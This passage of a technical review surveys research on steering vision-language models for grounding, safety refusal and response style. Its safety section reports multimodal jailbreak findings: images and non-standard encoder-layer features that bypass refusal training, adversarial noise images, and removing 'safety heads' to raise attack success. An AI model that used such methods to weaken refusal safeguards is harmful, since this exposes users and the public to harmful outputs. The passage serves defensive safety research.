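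Choosing heads separately for each picture worked much worse than using a fixed set, because a compact blob of attention in one picture may be on the wrong object. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, accuracy was 67.4% with per-picture selection and 87.2% with fixed heads. The same problem could affect methods such as the one in *Vision-Language Introspection* (2026), which picks heads for each input by the strength of their attention, though that method has a different purpose.

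Kang and colleagues only read the attention maps and did not edit any heads, so their results don't show that the model uses these three heads to answer or that strengthening them would improve grounding.

### Boosting attention to the image

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, did change attention. They had noticed that LLaVA-1.5-7B attends less to the image in layers 5 to 18 when it names an invented object. The heads also tend to look at different objects from one another. Their edit adds a bias to each image token's score in every head of those layers:

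b(p) = α · average over heads of |S(p)|

The formula is meant to boost patches that many heads attend to. But because it takes an absolute value, a patch that every head scores −4 gets the same boost as one that every head scores +4, so the formula can also favour patches that all heads ignore.

Although the method uses information from individual heads, it doesn't select any. Fourteen layers of 32 heads make 448, or 44% of the decoder. The table shows the results for 500 pictures. We can estimate recall from the published figures, if we take precision P to be 1 minus CHAIR-I, as

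recall = F1·P / (2P − F1)

| Layers edited (numbered from 0) | Heads changed | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | F1 | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.0 | 15.6 | 76.7 | 70% |
| 0–4 | 160 | 31.0 | 10.4 | 77.1 | 68% |
| 5–18 | 448 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 76.1 | 64% |
| 19–26 | 256 | 53.4 | 14.3 | 77.5 | 71% |
| 27–31 | 160 | 53.4 | 15.7 | 77.2 | 71% |
| None, captions cut at 64 tokens | 0 | 23.8 | 8.0 | 74.7 | 63% |

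The main edit barely changes F1, but it lowers recall by about six points. Stopping the unedited model after 64 tokens (last row) gives a slightly lower CHAIR-S than the edit does on full captions, with similar recall. When both versions had the 64-token limit, the edit still lowered CHAIR-S from 23.8 to 18.2, but this drop is far smaller than the 28 points in the main comparison.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers are the best place to intervene. But editing the first five layers achieved most of the same reduction in hallucination as editing the middle layers, with about a third as many heads and a slightly higher F1, so the case against early layers is weak. Editing layers 19 to 26 improved CHAIR-I and F1 slightly but not CHAIR-S, and editing layers 27 to 31 changed little. The weak effects of editing late layers fit the depth sweep by Zhou, Hu and colleagues, in which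 edits to visual information in this model had lost most of their effect by layer 12.

Averaging over heads also worked better than boosting each head according to its own scores, as the earlier method PAI does. In the same layers of Shikra-7B, CHAIR-S (lower is better) was 23.8 with averaging and 45.8 with PAI's version. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the gap was only 1.6 points. The study has no random-head control. It also measures the edit's effect only on captions, so we don't know how the edit affects other tasks.

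### Steering attention across a video

The same kind of bias can direct attention to particular moments in a video. Chu and Lao (2026), in *HAS*, start with a separate model that gives each frame a highlight score h between 0 and 1. They then change the attention scores of that frame's tokens:

S' = S + g·β·log(h + ε)

The gate g controls how far the edit applies to a given head, β is the strength, and ε is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Chu and Lao learn g and β from reference summaries with the model frozen, and a penalty pushes most gates towards zero.

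This could come close to deleting the lowest-scoring frame's tokens, although they describe it as soft steering that keeps every frame available. They rescale the highlight scores so that the lowest is exactly zero. If g·β were 1 and ε were 0.001, that frame's tokens would keep only a thousandth of their original weight.

The bias could also shift attention from the video as a whole to the text in a model that places video and text tokens in one sequence, such as Video-LLaVA, because it is almost never positive. Suppose half of a head's attention goes to the video, split evenly between a frame with h = 1 and one with h near 0. With g·β = 1, the video's share drops to about a third.

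HAS averaged 50.1 across several models on a measure of factual consistency for summaries of scientific talks. Two of those models scored 40.1 and 42.1 without HAS, and full fine-tuning raised one of them to 71.9. The results for ranking frames by importance are less clear. On one dataset, HAS scored 0.298 on one rank correlation, against 0.296 for the best earlier method, and 0.335 against 0.378 on another. Chu and Lao don't say how many heads the edit uses, and they report no comparison with random heads and no tests outside video summaries. The gains could therefore come entirely from the highlight scores rather than the choice of heads.

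### From heads to neurons with HONES

The feed-forward sublayers have even smaller units, called neurons. Each neuron is one of the numbers between the sublayer's two matrices. It adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by its activation z, to the residual stream. *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) introduces HONES, a method that uses heads to find important neurons and then edits only the neurons.

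HONES first replaces each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and measures how much the task score drops. If these outputs are the vectors that the sublayer sums, the replacement amounts to deleting the head and scaling up the other 31 by about 3%. Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid setting heads to zero, but this replacement is hardly gentler. They keep the top 30 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and the top 25 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because removing more did little further damage.

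Next, HONES measures how far each neuron pushes the last input token's state towards the correct answer:

c = z · (w · u)

Here w is the neuron's fixed vector and u is the direction of the answer's tokens in the output layer. HONES computes c again with each important head replaced, and keeps any drop:

importance = Σ (weight of head) × average of max(0, c − c with that head replaced)

Suppose a neuron contributes 0.8 towards "cat", and this contribution falls to 0.5 without head A but rises to 0.9 without head B. The drop is 0.3 for A and counts as 0 for B. If A has a weight of 0.75, the neuron's importance is 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225. The method therefore gives higher scores to neurons whose support for the right answer depends on the important heads.

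Wang and colleagues tested it on question answering, reading marked text in pictures (OCR), captioning, and matching pictures with captions (retrieval). They used 7,000 images to find neurons, 2,000 to tune the edits and 3,000 to test them. The table shows the average relative drop in score over the four tasks after switching off the top 1% of neurons (about 3,500 in LLaVA-1.5-7B).

| How the neurons were chosen | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
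|---|---|---|
| HONES | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| HONES with random heads | 6.9% | 11.6% |
| HONES without heads | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| Highest average activation | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| Most often active | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| Random neurons | 1.2% | 2.0% |

The random-head row is the most informative because it shows that the choice of heads matters a lot. The activation-based methods are weaker competitors because, unlike HONES, they don't use the correct answers. Wang and colleagues also tested stronger methods, but only on question answering. In LLaVA, HONES caused a drop of 27.3%, compared with 20.8% for the best competitor, which uses gradients. The OCR comparison needs checking, because the paper lists exactly the same drops in both models for three activation-based methods (10.40%, 15.50% and −1.87%), which looks like a copying error.

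To improve the model, the researchers learned a separate scaling factor for each chosen neuron, with a penalty for moving far from the original model's predictions. The table shows gains over the unedited model, in points on each task's usual measure. "One factor" means multiplying all the chosen neurons by the same tuned number.

| Task | LLaVA, one factor | LLaVA, separate factors | Qwen, one factor | Qwen, separate factors |
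|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | +1.4 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| OCR | +1.8 | +2.6 | +0.7 | +2.1 |
| Captioning | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Retrieval | +2.3 | +3.0 | +0.4 | +1.2 |

Learning factors for random neurons changed scores by only −0.3 to +0.2 points, so the gains depend on which neurons are edited. These gains are small compared with the damage from switching the neurons off, so a neuron can be necessary for a task without limiting how well the model does it.

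Wang and colleagues report each steering edit's score only on the kind of task they tuned it for, but their ablations provide some evidence about side effects. Switching off the neurons important only for question answering lowered LLaVA's score on that task by 5.9% and its scores on the other tasks by 1.3 to 1.5%. Switching off those important only for retrieval lowered the retrieval score by 2.7% but raised the OCR score by 2.3% and the captioning score by 2.7%.

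However, the steering uses neurons that several tasks share, because these had larger effects. In Qwen, switching off the neurons shared by question answering and retrieval lowered the question-answering score by 26.0% and the retrieval score by 3.4%. The paper reports no OCR or captioning results for this group, so we can't tell how editing these neurons affects other tasks.

Which neurons matter also depends on the pictures. In LLaVA, the most important shared group for captioning included neurons used for OCR, and switching off that group lowered the captioning score by 14.3%. After Wang and colleagues covered the writing in the pictures, the drop was only 4.4%, and a group without the OCR neurons became more important.

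### Finer control than a whole layer

The random controls show that it matters which heads and neurons are edited. Besides HONES, the best evidence comes from Sandhu and colleagues, who trained a small adapter restricted to their 32 heads and another, in the same way, on random heads from the same layers. The random version did no better than the baseline on 200 separate images. A test that small could miss a small gain, since a CHAIR-S score near 50% would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The control also covers only the trained adapter, not their second edit, which changes the model only at run time. Still, because the random heads came from the same layers, the result rules out the possibility that any head at the right depth would work.

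Researchers can find important heads, but none of these studies tests whether editing them is more precise than editing a whole layer, meaning that it gives the same improvement with fewer side effects. The largest drop in hallucination came from changing 448 heads at once, and the neurons with the largest effects serve more than one task. Head edits do offer some options that layer edits don't, because scaling heads or changing their attention can do things that a fixed vector can't.

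## Experiments on safety and refusal

A vision-language model may refuse a harmful request in text but comply when an image conveys the same request. A useful edit has to restore refusal of harmful requests without changing responses to harmless ones, so it helps to know which parts of the model distinguish between the two.

In *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests using activations from LLaVA-1.5-7B's vision encoder or its decoder.

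| Benchmark | Where the harm lies | Accuracy from the encoder | Accuracy from the decoder's last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | In the picture | 92.6–94.0% | 95.4% |
| VLGuard | In the picture or the text | 50.0% | 98.4% |

The vision encoder never receives the request, so an edit there can only change how readily the model refuses in general. It can't make the model refuse a harmful question about a photograph while answering a harmless one about the same photograph.

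Some of VLGuard's pictures are themselves harmful, so by this argument the classifier should have scored above 50% on VLGuard. It scored 50%, exactly what it would get by giving every example the same label, so it may have failed to learn.

### Feeding the decoder from another encoder layer

Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Alignment*, passed features from encoder layers other than the usual layer 23 through LLaVA-1.5's unchanged connector. They paired harmful written requests with unrelated, harmless pictures. The model often complied with requests it refused when given the usual features. They found the same weakness in LLaVA-NeXT and in Llama 3.2 Vision, a cross-attention model, though the effect varied irregularly from layer to layer.

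Bachu and colleagues then repaired LLaVA-1.5 by training its decoder. The table shows attack success rates before and after this training on one of their three test sets. The rates are based first on the judgments of Llama Guard, a model that labels responses harmful or harmless, and then on those of three human raters. The last column gives accuracy on VQA-v2, a set of ordinary questions about pictures.

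| Encoder layers used | Llama Guard | Human raters | VQA-v2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.4% → 45.2% | 29.5% → 17.5% | 24.8% → 24.9% |
| 9–16 | 70.0% → 47.5% | 55.1% → 20.0% | 47.3% → 46.5% |
| 17–24 | 48.5% → 21.3% | 66.0% → 12.7% | 74.1% → 73.3% |

Before the repair, Llama Guard rated the early layers worst, while the human raters rated the late layers worst. They probably differed because features from early layers sometimes produce incoherent answers, or answers that agree to a request without giving any help. Llama Guard flagged one such agreement as harmful, but a person might not. On another test set, the human raters found the middle layers worst, so the study doesn't establish which layers are most dangerous. The test set in the table also contains only ten different requests, each combined with ten pictures.

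Bachu and colleagues' more convincing explanation is that safety training only used features from the encoder's usual layer, so features from any other layer put the decoder in an unfamiliar state where that training doesn't hold. The VQA-v2 scores fit this, because a decoder that answers only a quarter of ordinary questions correctly can't be making much sense of its input. The paper also describes harmful information as unevenly spread across the encoder's layers, which is a strange description of an experiment with harmless pictures.

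A user of a hosted model can't choose the encoder layer, so the weakness matters more to developers who stop the encoder before its last layer to save time, or who combine features from several layers to improve accuracy.

### A repair in the decoder

For the repair, Bachu and colleagues kept the encoder and connector frozen. They trained small LoRA adapters in the decoder by reinforcement learning while feeding it features from one chosen encoder layer. The reward for answer y to request x was

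R = r(x, y) − η · KL(trained model ‖ original model)

Here r is the score from a separate model trained on human preferences. The second term penalises the decoder for moving away from its original behaviour, and η sets the size of the penalty. The method's theoretical guarantee of improvement covers only the average reward at the layer used in training. It does not extend to other layers, or to harms that the reward model misses.

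Attack success fell for every group of layers on all three test sets. It fell from 50.6% to 10.5% on requests from the same collection as the training data, but only from 62.7% to 42.4% on requests from another collection. On the table's test set, reinforcement learning lowered average attack success from 64.6% to 38.0%, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered it only to 55.1%.

The paper's headline improvements are up to 48% in attack success and 33.64% in toxicity. Neither figure matches a row of its results, although pooling the three test sets gives relative reductions of about 49% and 34%. The toxicity figure deserves less weight because the scoring tool responds to wording rather than meaning. It scored a refusal that repeated the request's wording at 42 and a bare apology at 1.7.

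To check for over-refusal, Bachu and colleagues used 150 XSTest requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a programmer's question about killing a process. The average refusal rate fell slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, so the model's improved safety didn't come from refusing more requests of every kind.

The fault therefore appeared when the encoder's output changed, and training the decoder reduced it. This doesn't show that the decoder is the best place for the repair, because Bachu and colleagues didn't try retraining the connector. A retrained connector might also work if it turned each layer's features into inputs like those the decoder was trained on. They repaired only LLaVA-1.5, and only for one encoder layer at a time, so a model that combines layers would need a more general repair.

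### How a picture moves the decoder away from refusal

The usual encoder layer doesn't guarantee refusal either, because a picture can still put the decoder in a state where refusal works poorly. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, studied this in three models that accept text, pictures and sound. They began with harmful requests in plain text and compared the decoder's state at the last prompt token when the model refused and when it complied:

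r = mean(h, refused) − mean(h, complied)

This is the refusal direction. They then compared the same requests with and without pictures or sound:

g_raw = mean(h with picture or sound − h as text)

They removed the part of this shift that lies along r, as Revis does with its guessing direction, which left g, the drift direction. On their account, text requests that the model refuses are separated along r from those it answers. An image moves both groups along g, and the further they move, the more they overlap along r, so the model has no clear signal for which requests to refuse.

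In all three models, more drift went with more overlap and a higher attack success rate. But requests presented only as pictures drifted furthest, and a model may fail to refuse those for other reasons, such as having trouble reading the writing in the picture. To test whether drift itself matters, Guo and colleagues subtracted it:

h' = h − λg

They did this at every decoder layer, but only while the model processed the prompt. Raising λ generally lowered attack success. A small λ sometimes also improved performance on ordinary tasks, but a large one reduced it, presumably because drift carries information about the picture that the model needs.

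The subtraction can't directly increase refusal at the layer where it takes place. Suppose r is (1, 0), g is (0, 1) and the state is (2, 5). With λ = 2, the state becomes (2, 3), and its refusal coordinate is still 2. Any increase has to come from what later layers do with the altered state. Guo and colleagues measured this as

S = (h̃ · r − h₀ · r) / |r|

where h₀ is the original state at a later layer and h̃ is the state there after earlier layers have received the edit. If the refusal coordinate rises from 2 to 3, S is 1. Harmful requests that the model had originally answered moved furthest towards refusal, while harmless ones barely moved. This suggests that the decoder could still recognise many of the harmful requests once the edit had removed some of the drift.

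Guo and colleagues don't report a comparison with a random direction of the same size, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the model in any direction. But the effect differs between harmful and harmless requests, which makes disturbance less likely to be the whole explanation.

### What drift correction costs

Using one λ for all inputs forces a choice between safety and usefulness. ReGap, the adaptive version, first applies a weak correction (λ = 0.1) and measures S at one later layer. If S is above a threshold, ReGap applies a strong correction. Otherwise, it applies a weak one.

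The table compares ReGap with two alternatives. One adds the refusal direction to the state of every input. The other, ShiftDC, compares each input with a text version and removes the part of the shift along r, which ReGap leaves unchanged. Lower attack success is better, as is higher accuracy on OmniBench and MMMU-Pro, two tests of general ability.

| Model | Edit | Attack success, picture requests | Attack success, MM-SafetyBench | OmniBench | MMMU-Pro |
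|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | None | 82.1% | 76.8% | 32.4% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Refusal direction | 3.5% | 1.8% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | ShiftDC | 53.0% | 46.3% | 28.0% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | ReGap | 17.1% | 14.2% | 34.8% | 25.4% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | None | 86.4% | 69.8% | 47.8% | 43.4% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Refusal direction | 6.5% | 23.6% | 30.4% | 16.2% |
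| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | ShiftDC | 70.7% | 57.6% | 47.6% | 42.5% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | ReGap | 30.6% | 65.4% | 49.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | None | 83.8% | 58.1% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Refusal direction | 49.8% | 21.0% | 35.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | ShiftDC | 54.1% | 26.9% | 49.2% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | ReGap | 48.5% | 36.3% | 49.6% | 50.6% |

A low attack success rate can be misleading. Adding the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B reduced attack success to nearly zero, but OmniBench accuracy fell to 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to false refusals. This is plausible, but they measured only accuracy, which broken output would also lower.

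ReGap avoids this drawback partly by leaving harmless inputs unchanged. For pictures, the weak correction it applies to inputs classified as harmless is zero in MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni, so in these two models ReGap depends as much on detecting harmful inputs as on correcting them. Its threshold correctly classified at least 98.6% of harmless picture inputs in every model. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, harmless inputs receive a correction of 0.15, but general ability still rose slightly.

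The harmless examples were ordinary instructions, so they don't test how ReGap treats innocent requests that sound dangerous. Guo and colleagues say future work should measure false refusals.

ReGap also worked unevenly on new requests. Guo and colleagues set its threshold using part of the benchmark that supplied the picture requests in the table. On MM-SafetyBench, which they didn't use to set the threshold, ReGap reduced attack success in MiniCPM-o-4.5 only from 69.8% to 65.4%. ShiftDC did better on this benchmark in both MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni. Since removing either part of the shift can reduce attack success, these results don't show that drift away from the refusal direction is the whole problem.

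For requests that combine sound and text, the published settings set the strong correction for MiniCPM-o-4.5 to zero, which would leave nearly all harmful inputs unchanged. Yet the reported attack success rate on these requests fell from 35.2% to 16.6%, so either the published setting or the reported result is probably wrong.

### Carrying a later state back to an earlier layer

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* that refusal is weak because the decoder layers that matter most for it come before the model has fully processed the request's meaning. In MiniGPT-v2, plots of the last token's state show harmful and harmless inputs mixed in early layers, separated around layer 15 and mixed again near the end. Their method, SASA, takes the state from a later layer that better captures this meaning and uses it at an earlier layer.

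In LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, SASA replaces the state at layer 13 with its projection onto the state at layer 15:

h'₁₃ = [(h₁₃ · h₁₅) / |h₁₅|²] h₁₅

If h₁₃ is (4, 0) and h₁₅ is (1, 1), the new state is (2, 2), which lies along the layer-15 state. The layer-13 state affects only the new state's length and sign. In effect, the model sends its layer-15 state through layers 14 and 15 a second time. In Qwen-VL, SASA projects from layer 18 to layer 17.

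SASA uses a classifier to block requests that look harmful, rather than relying on the model to refuse. The classifier uses the output layer's scores before the model generates its first word. The best measure of the projection is therefore how much it helps this classifier.

| Model | Harmful VLGuard requests caught, without → with projection | Harmless MM-Vet questions flagged, without → with projection |
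|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2 | 86.8% → 89.4% | 30.3% → 13.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.2% → 94.4% | 12.5% → 4.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 82.1% → 90.6% | 22.0% → 5.3% |

The projection helped in every model, but SASA still flagged 4% to 13% of MM-Vet's harmless questions. On two other sets of harmless questions, it flagged fewer than 0.5%. The false alarms lowered MM-Vet accuracy modestly, from 19.7% to 17.2% in MiniGPT-v2 and by less in the other two models.

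The evidence for the timing explanation is weaker. In LLaVA-1.5, projecting the layer-15 state onto layers 12, 13 or 14 gave overall classification accuracies of 97.7%, 98.5% and 97.7%. Using it at layer 17, which reverses the idea of giving an early layer better understanding, still gave 95.7%, though the classifier then flagged 29% of the MM-Vet questions. Moving a state to an earlier layer seems to work better than moving it to a later one, but the exact layer matters little. These results also don't show that the model itself would refuse more often without the classifier.

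### Heads that support refusal

Removing parts of the decoder tests more directly what refusal depends on. Zheng and colleagues looked for attention heads whose activations distinguish harmful from harmless requests. When they trained probes on 10% of the data, probes on more than half of the heads were over 80% accurate, so this did little to narrow the selection. They then cut the training data to two examples and kept the heads whose probes still did well, which they call safety heads.

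Removing 32 safety heads from LLaVA-1.5-7B, about 3% of the decoder's heads, lowered the refusal rate by 15% and had almost no effect on the MM-Vet score. Removing 32 random heads badly damaged general ability and produced irrelevant answers. When Zheng and colleagues removed 64 safety heads, the MM-Vet score also fell sharply, so removing many of these heads harms more than refusal.

The random heads are a less useful control for refusal itself, because it is unclear from the paper's description whether removing them raised or lowered the refusal rate. According to another sentence in the paper, refusals increase as more safety heads are removed, which contradicts the main finding and is probably a slip.

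Zheng and colleagues repeated the removal on pictures with hidden noise designed to weaken refusal:

| Measure | No heads removed | 16 removed | 32 removed | 64 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 65.1% | 70.8% | 69.9% | 93.4% |
| MM-Vet score | 30.8 | 32.0 | 33.7 | 29.3 |

Removing 16 or 32 heads had a small effect, and removing 64 had a large one. MM-Vet fell by only 1.5 points this time, perhaps because the probes selected different heads. Attack success here is the share of answers without a typical refusal phrase, so an incoherent answer also counts as a success. The fairly steady MM-Vet score suggests that incoherence doesn't explain most of the increase in attack success.

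Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect from far fewer heads. They ranked heads by how much removing each one rotated the main direction of the final layer's activations on refused requests, and excluded heads that also ranked highly on harmless questions. Removing the top five heads raised attack success by 59 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 67 in MiniGPT-v2. The average increase across three models was 47 points, which implies only about 15 for the third, Qwen-VL.

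These increases are easy to overinterpret because the test used only requests that the model had refused. Attack success therefore started at zero, and any disturbance could only raise it. The refused requests may also have been unusual, since LLaVA-1.5 refused only 2% of the MM-SafetyBench requests in the main test. Removing five random heads for comparison would show how much of the increase depends on which heads are removed.

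Zheng and colleagues also found fewer safety heads in LLaVA when harmful requests came with pictures than when they came as text. They conclude that adding vision to a language model reduces the number of safety heads. But both counts come from the same model, so the heads are still there. Fewer of them distinguish harmful requests when they include pictures, which fits the drift account. Safety fine-tuning raised the refusal rate from 41.9% to 81.3% and also increased the number of safety heads.

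None of these experiments strengthened the heads to see whether refusal would recover. Zheng and colleagues used the heads to detect harmful requests. They apply a classifier to the safety heads' activations before the model generates its first word. If the classifier flags a request as harmful, the system adds a warning to the prompt and generates the answer again. On MM-SafetyBench, this lowered the attack success rate in LLaVA-1.5 from 87.2% to 3.6%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from about 5% to 10%. In Qwen-VL-Chat, they rose only from 2.9% to 3.5%. With AdaShield, a defence that relies on protective prompts, LLaVA-1.5 refused 33% of harmless requests and Qwen-VL-Chat refused 63%.

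### Damping neurons that respond to toxic content

*SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) edits neurons in the decoder's feed-forward sublayers, after the image and text have been combined. It aims to reduce toxic content rather than trigger refusal. To find the neurons, Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 2,163 pairs of toxic and harmless examples by having models write toxic responses to harmful pictures, then rewriting each response to make it safe.

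For each neuron, they took its highest activation over all image and text tokens and calculated how well this number separates toxic from harmless examples. The measure, a, is an AUC. If a is above a threshold, SGM multiplies the neuron's activation by

λ = 2(1 − a)

A neuron with an AUC of 0.75 keeps half its activation, and one with an AUC of 0.9 keeps a fifth. SGM leaves neurons below the threshold unchanged. This scaling is gentler than removing neurons, though a neuron that separates the examples perfectly would lose all of its activation.

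On MM-SafetyBench pictures that combine a generated image with text, SGM lowered the share of harmful answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B from 44% to 6%. Adding ECSO, which replaces the picture with a text description if the model's first answer seems unsafe, lowered the share to 4%. The effect varied by topic, with harmful answers falling from 48% to zero for economic harm and from 36% to 12% for political lobbying. Most of the topic rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 examples per topic, so small differences between topics mean little.

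Wang and colleagues report that the improvement doesn't come simply from more refusals. This makes sense because they chose the neurons by contrasting toxic and safe responses. A neuron could score highly because it responds to abusive language, even if it plays no role in refusal.

SGM's results also show why the studies' attack success rates aren't comparable. All three start from an unedited LLaVA-1.5-7B and use MM-SafetyBench pictures that combine a generated image with writing:

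| Study | What counts as a failure | Failure rate without an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, SASA | No refusal phrase | 97.9% |
| Zheng and colleagues | No refusal phrase | 87.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, SGM | Harmful answer, judged by GPT-4 with human checks | 44% |

The studies use different requests, but the scoring must explain much of the gap. The first rule counts refusal phrases, so a vague or harmless answer without an apology is a failure under that rule but a success under the second. The first rule therefore favours edits that make the model refuse, and would undervalue SGM if it made the model give a harmless answer instead. SGM's 6% can't be ranked against the 3.6% from Zheng and colleagues' detector.

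### When an edit for something else changes refusal

In March 2026, research on text-only models found that steering vectors meant for other behaviours can also alter refusal. The same could happen in a vision-language model, because its decoder is a language model with similar directions for refusal.

The simplest way is for a vector to point partly along the refusal direction. Adding a·v changes the state's refusal coordinate by

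a(v · r) / |r|

If the refusal direction r is (1, 0), adding the vector v = (0.3, 1) multiplied by a = 4 raises the refusal coordinate by 1.2, even though v is mostly perpendicular to r. If v is (−0.3, 1) instead, the coordinate falls by 1.2, and the model may become less likely to refuse.

Some vectors for grounding might also affect how a model refuses harmful requests. Revis's guessing direction, for example, comes partly from cases where the model declines to describe a missing picture. The decoder may represent this similarly to declining a harmful request, so an edit based on this direction could affect both.

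Removing a steering vector's component along r would prevent the direct change at that layer, but refusal could still change. The drift direction has no component along r, yet subtracting it changed refusal several layers later. Anyone who steers a model towards better grounding or a different style would have to test the edited model on harmful requests, and on harmless ones that sound dangerous, to find out whether refusal has changed.

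## Experiments on style and manner of response

The style of an answer includes its tone, length and focus, and whether the model asks for clarification before answering. An edit to style alone would change these without changing the facts.

A change in content can look like a change in style. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) edited the attention heads most closely linked to colour words in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The unedited model captioned one photograph "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater." Suppressing the heads changed the caption to "A small dachshund wearing a sweater", which reads as plainer but omits the colour. Amplifying them produced "A black and brown dog wearing a pink sweater", which adds the colours of the dog's coat and drops its breed. A change of style alone would keep the original details, as in "Look at this small dachshund in its pink sweater!"

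Focus is the hardest part of style to separate from content, because a caption that says more about one thing often leaves out another.

### Why the decoder is the likely place

Suppose a user sends the dachshund photograph twice, asking first for a one-word answer and then for a full description. LLaVA's encoder doesn't receive the request, so editing it can change the information about the dog that reaches the decoder but can't make one answer short and the other long.

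The encoder can still influence style. Specially chosen images are sometimes enough to shift the tone or form of an answer. Steering LLaVA-1.5's encoder with VTI also shortened captions about as much as steering its decoder did.

### Turning groups of words up and down

Basile and colleagues use a list of colour words to find heads linked to colour. Each word has a direction in the model's output layer, and the researchers measure how much of a head's output these directions can reproduce. If a head's output is (3, 4) and the only word on the list has direction (1, 0), the best reproduction is (3, 0), which accounts for 9/25, or 36%, of the output's squared length. They rank heads by this share over many pictures, then multiply the outputs of the top heads by −1 to suppress the words or by 5 to amplify them.

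Suppressing 16 attention heads, under 2% of the decoder's total, removed nearly all the words on a target list (colour, sentiment or quantity) from captions. The captions kept more than 80% of their original CIDEr score, which measures similarity to human captions. Amplifying 32 heads raised the number of target words by more than 60%.

The sentiment edits come closest to changing tone, but they change what a caption mentions more than how it is written. The original caption for another photograph was "A young woman with long brown hair and a smile." Suppressing sentiment produced "Girl with long brown hair blowing in the wind", which leaves out the smile.

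Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) map a model's hidden states to visual and textual concepts, and use these concepts to control the model without further training. The colour and sentiment lists come from their paper, *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*.

### A trained module in every decoder layer

*SteerVLM* (Sivakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small module to compute the edit instead of using a fixed vector. The module acts after the attention sublayer in every decoder layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the same weights in each layer. It has roughly 10 million parameters, equal to 0.14% of the model's.

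The user supplies two sentences, one for the attitude the answer should have and one for the attitude it should avoid. The module changes the activation x to

x' = x + λ(g ⊙ s)

Here s is the proposed change, g contains a number between 0 and 1 for each dimension, ⊙ multiplies the two vectors element by element, and λ sets the overall strength. If s is (2, −1), g is (0.9, 0.1) and λ is 1, the module adds (1.8, −0.1). s and g depend on the token and the layer. The module computes them from the activations for the two sentences and the activation the model would have had without steering. This requires an extra pass through the model, which nearly doubles the computation.

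To train SteerVLM, Sivakumar and colleagues built a dataset called VNIA from 61,391 web images and 463 prompts. One pair of prompts contrasts "Volunteering feels fulfilling" with "Volunteering feels like an obligation." A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote captions and short stories that imply the chosen belief without stating it. SteerVLM therefore learns to express attitudes, which are partly style and partly content.

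On five pairs of beliefs that SteerVLM had not seen in training, its average score from a judge model was 0.71 out of 1, compared with 0.57 for the best alternative, which adds an average difference vector. Human raters, who didn't know which method had produced each answer, scored two of the pairs out of 10. They gave SteerVLM an average of 7.1, the best alternative 6.2 and the method from Khayatan and colleagues 3.8, though SteerVLM led the best alternative by only 0.2 on one pair. The method from Khayatan and colleagues often returned empty text, perhaps because Sivakumar and colleagues derived its vectors from whole sentences instead of single words.

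The judge's scores should be treated with some caution. The paper names o4-mini as the judge in one place and Qwen2.5-VL-72B in another. If it was Qwen, the same model wrote the training examples and graded the results, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. The scoring criteria include avoiding unsupported claims, but the inputs listed for the judge don't include the picture. If that list is complete, the judge couldn't check the answers against the picture.

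The facts in the caption seem to change in one example, a heart-shaped flower arrangement with a guitar. The target attitude, given as a sentence, was that many plants make a home feel alive. SteerVLM's caption included "lush greenery" and a violin, neither of which appears in the five readable captions from other methods. The greenery fits the target attitude, so the module may have steered the caption toward it by adding content.

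In a separate test on POPE, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 86.4% when the two sentences described careful and careless use of the image. This gives some reassurance about grounding, but the steering was towards accuracy, so the test doesn't show whether a model steered towards an attitude still gets the facts right.

Sivakumar and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method and tested each version on 384 examples:

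| Version | Judge's score |
|---|---|
| Prompting without an example | 0.57 |
| Prompting with one example | 0.35 |
| SteerVLM without g | 0 |
| One value of g for all dimensions | 0.59 |
| No comparison with the unsteered activation | 0.69 |
| Only the layers with strong effects | 0.75 |
| Full SteerVLM | 0.78 |

Restricting the module to layers where it had strong effects lowered the score by only 0.03, so it doesn't need to act in every layer. Without g, the score was zero. Training probably failed in that case, since the paper describes g as essential for stability.

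Some of the module's advantage over prompting may come from learning the task rather than from steering towards the belief, because the module was trained on stories. When asked for a short story about a Ferris wheel, the model described the picture at λ = 0 but wrote something closer to a story at λ = 1.

### Asking which man the user means

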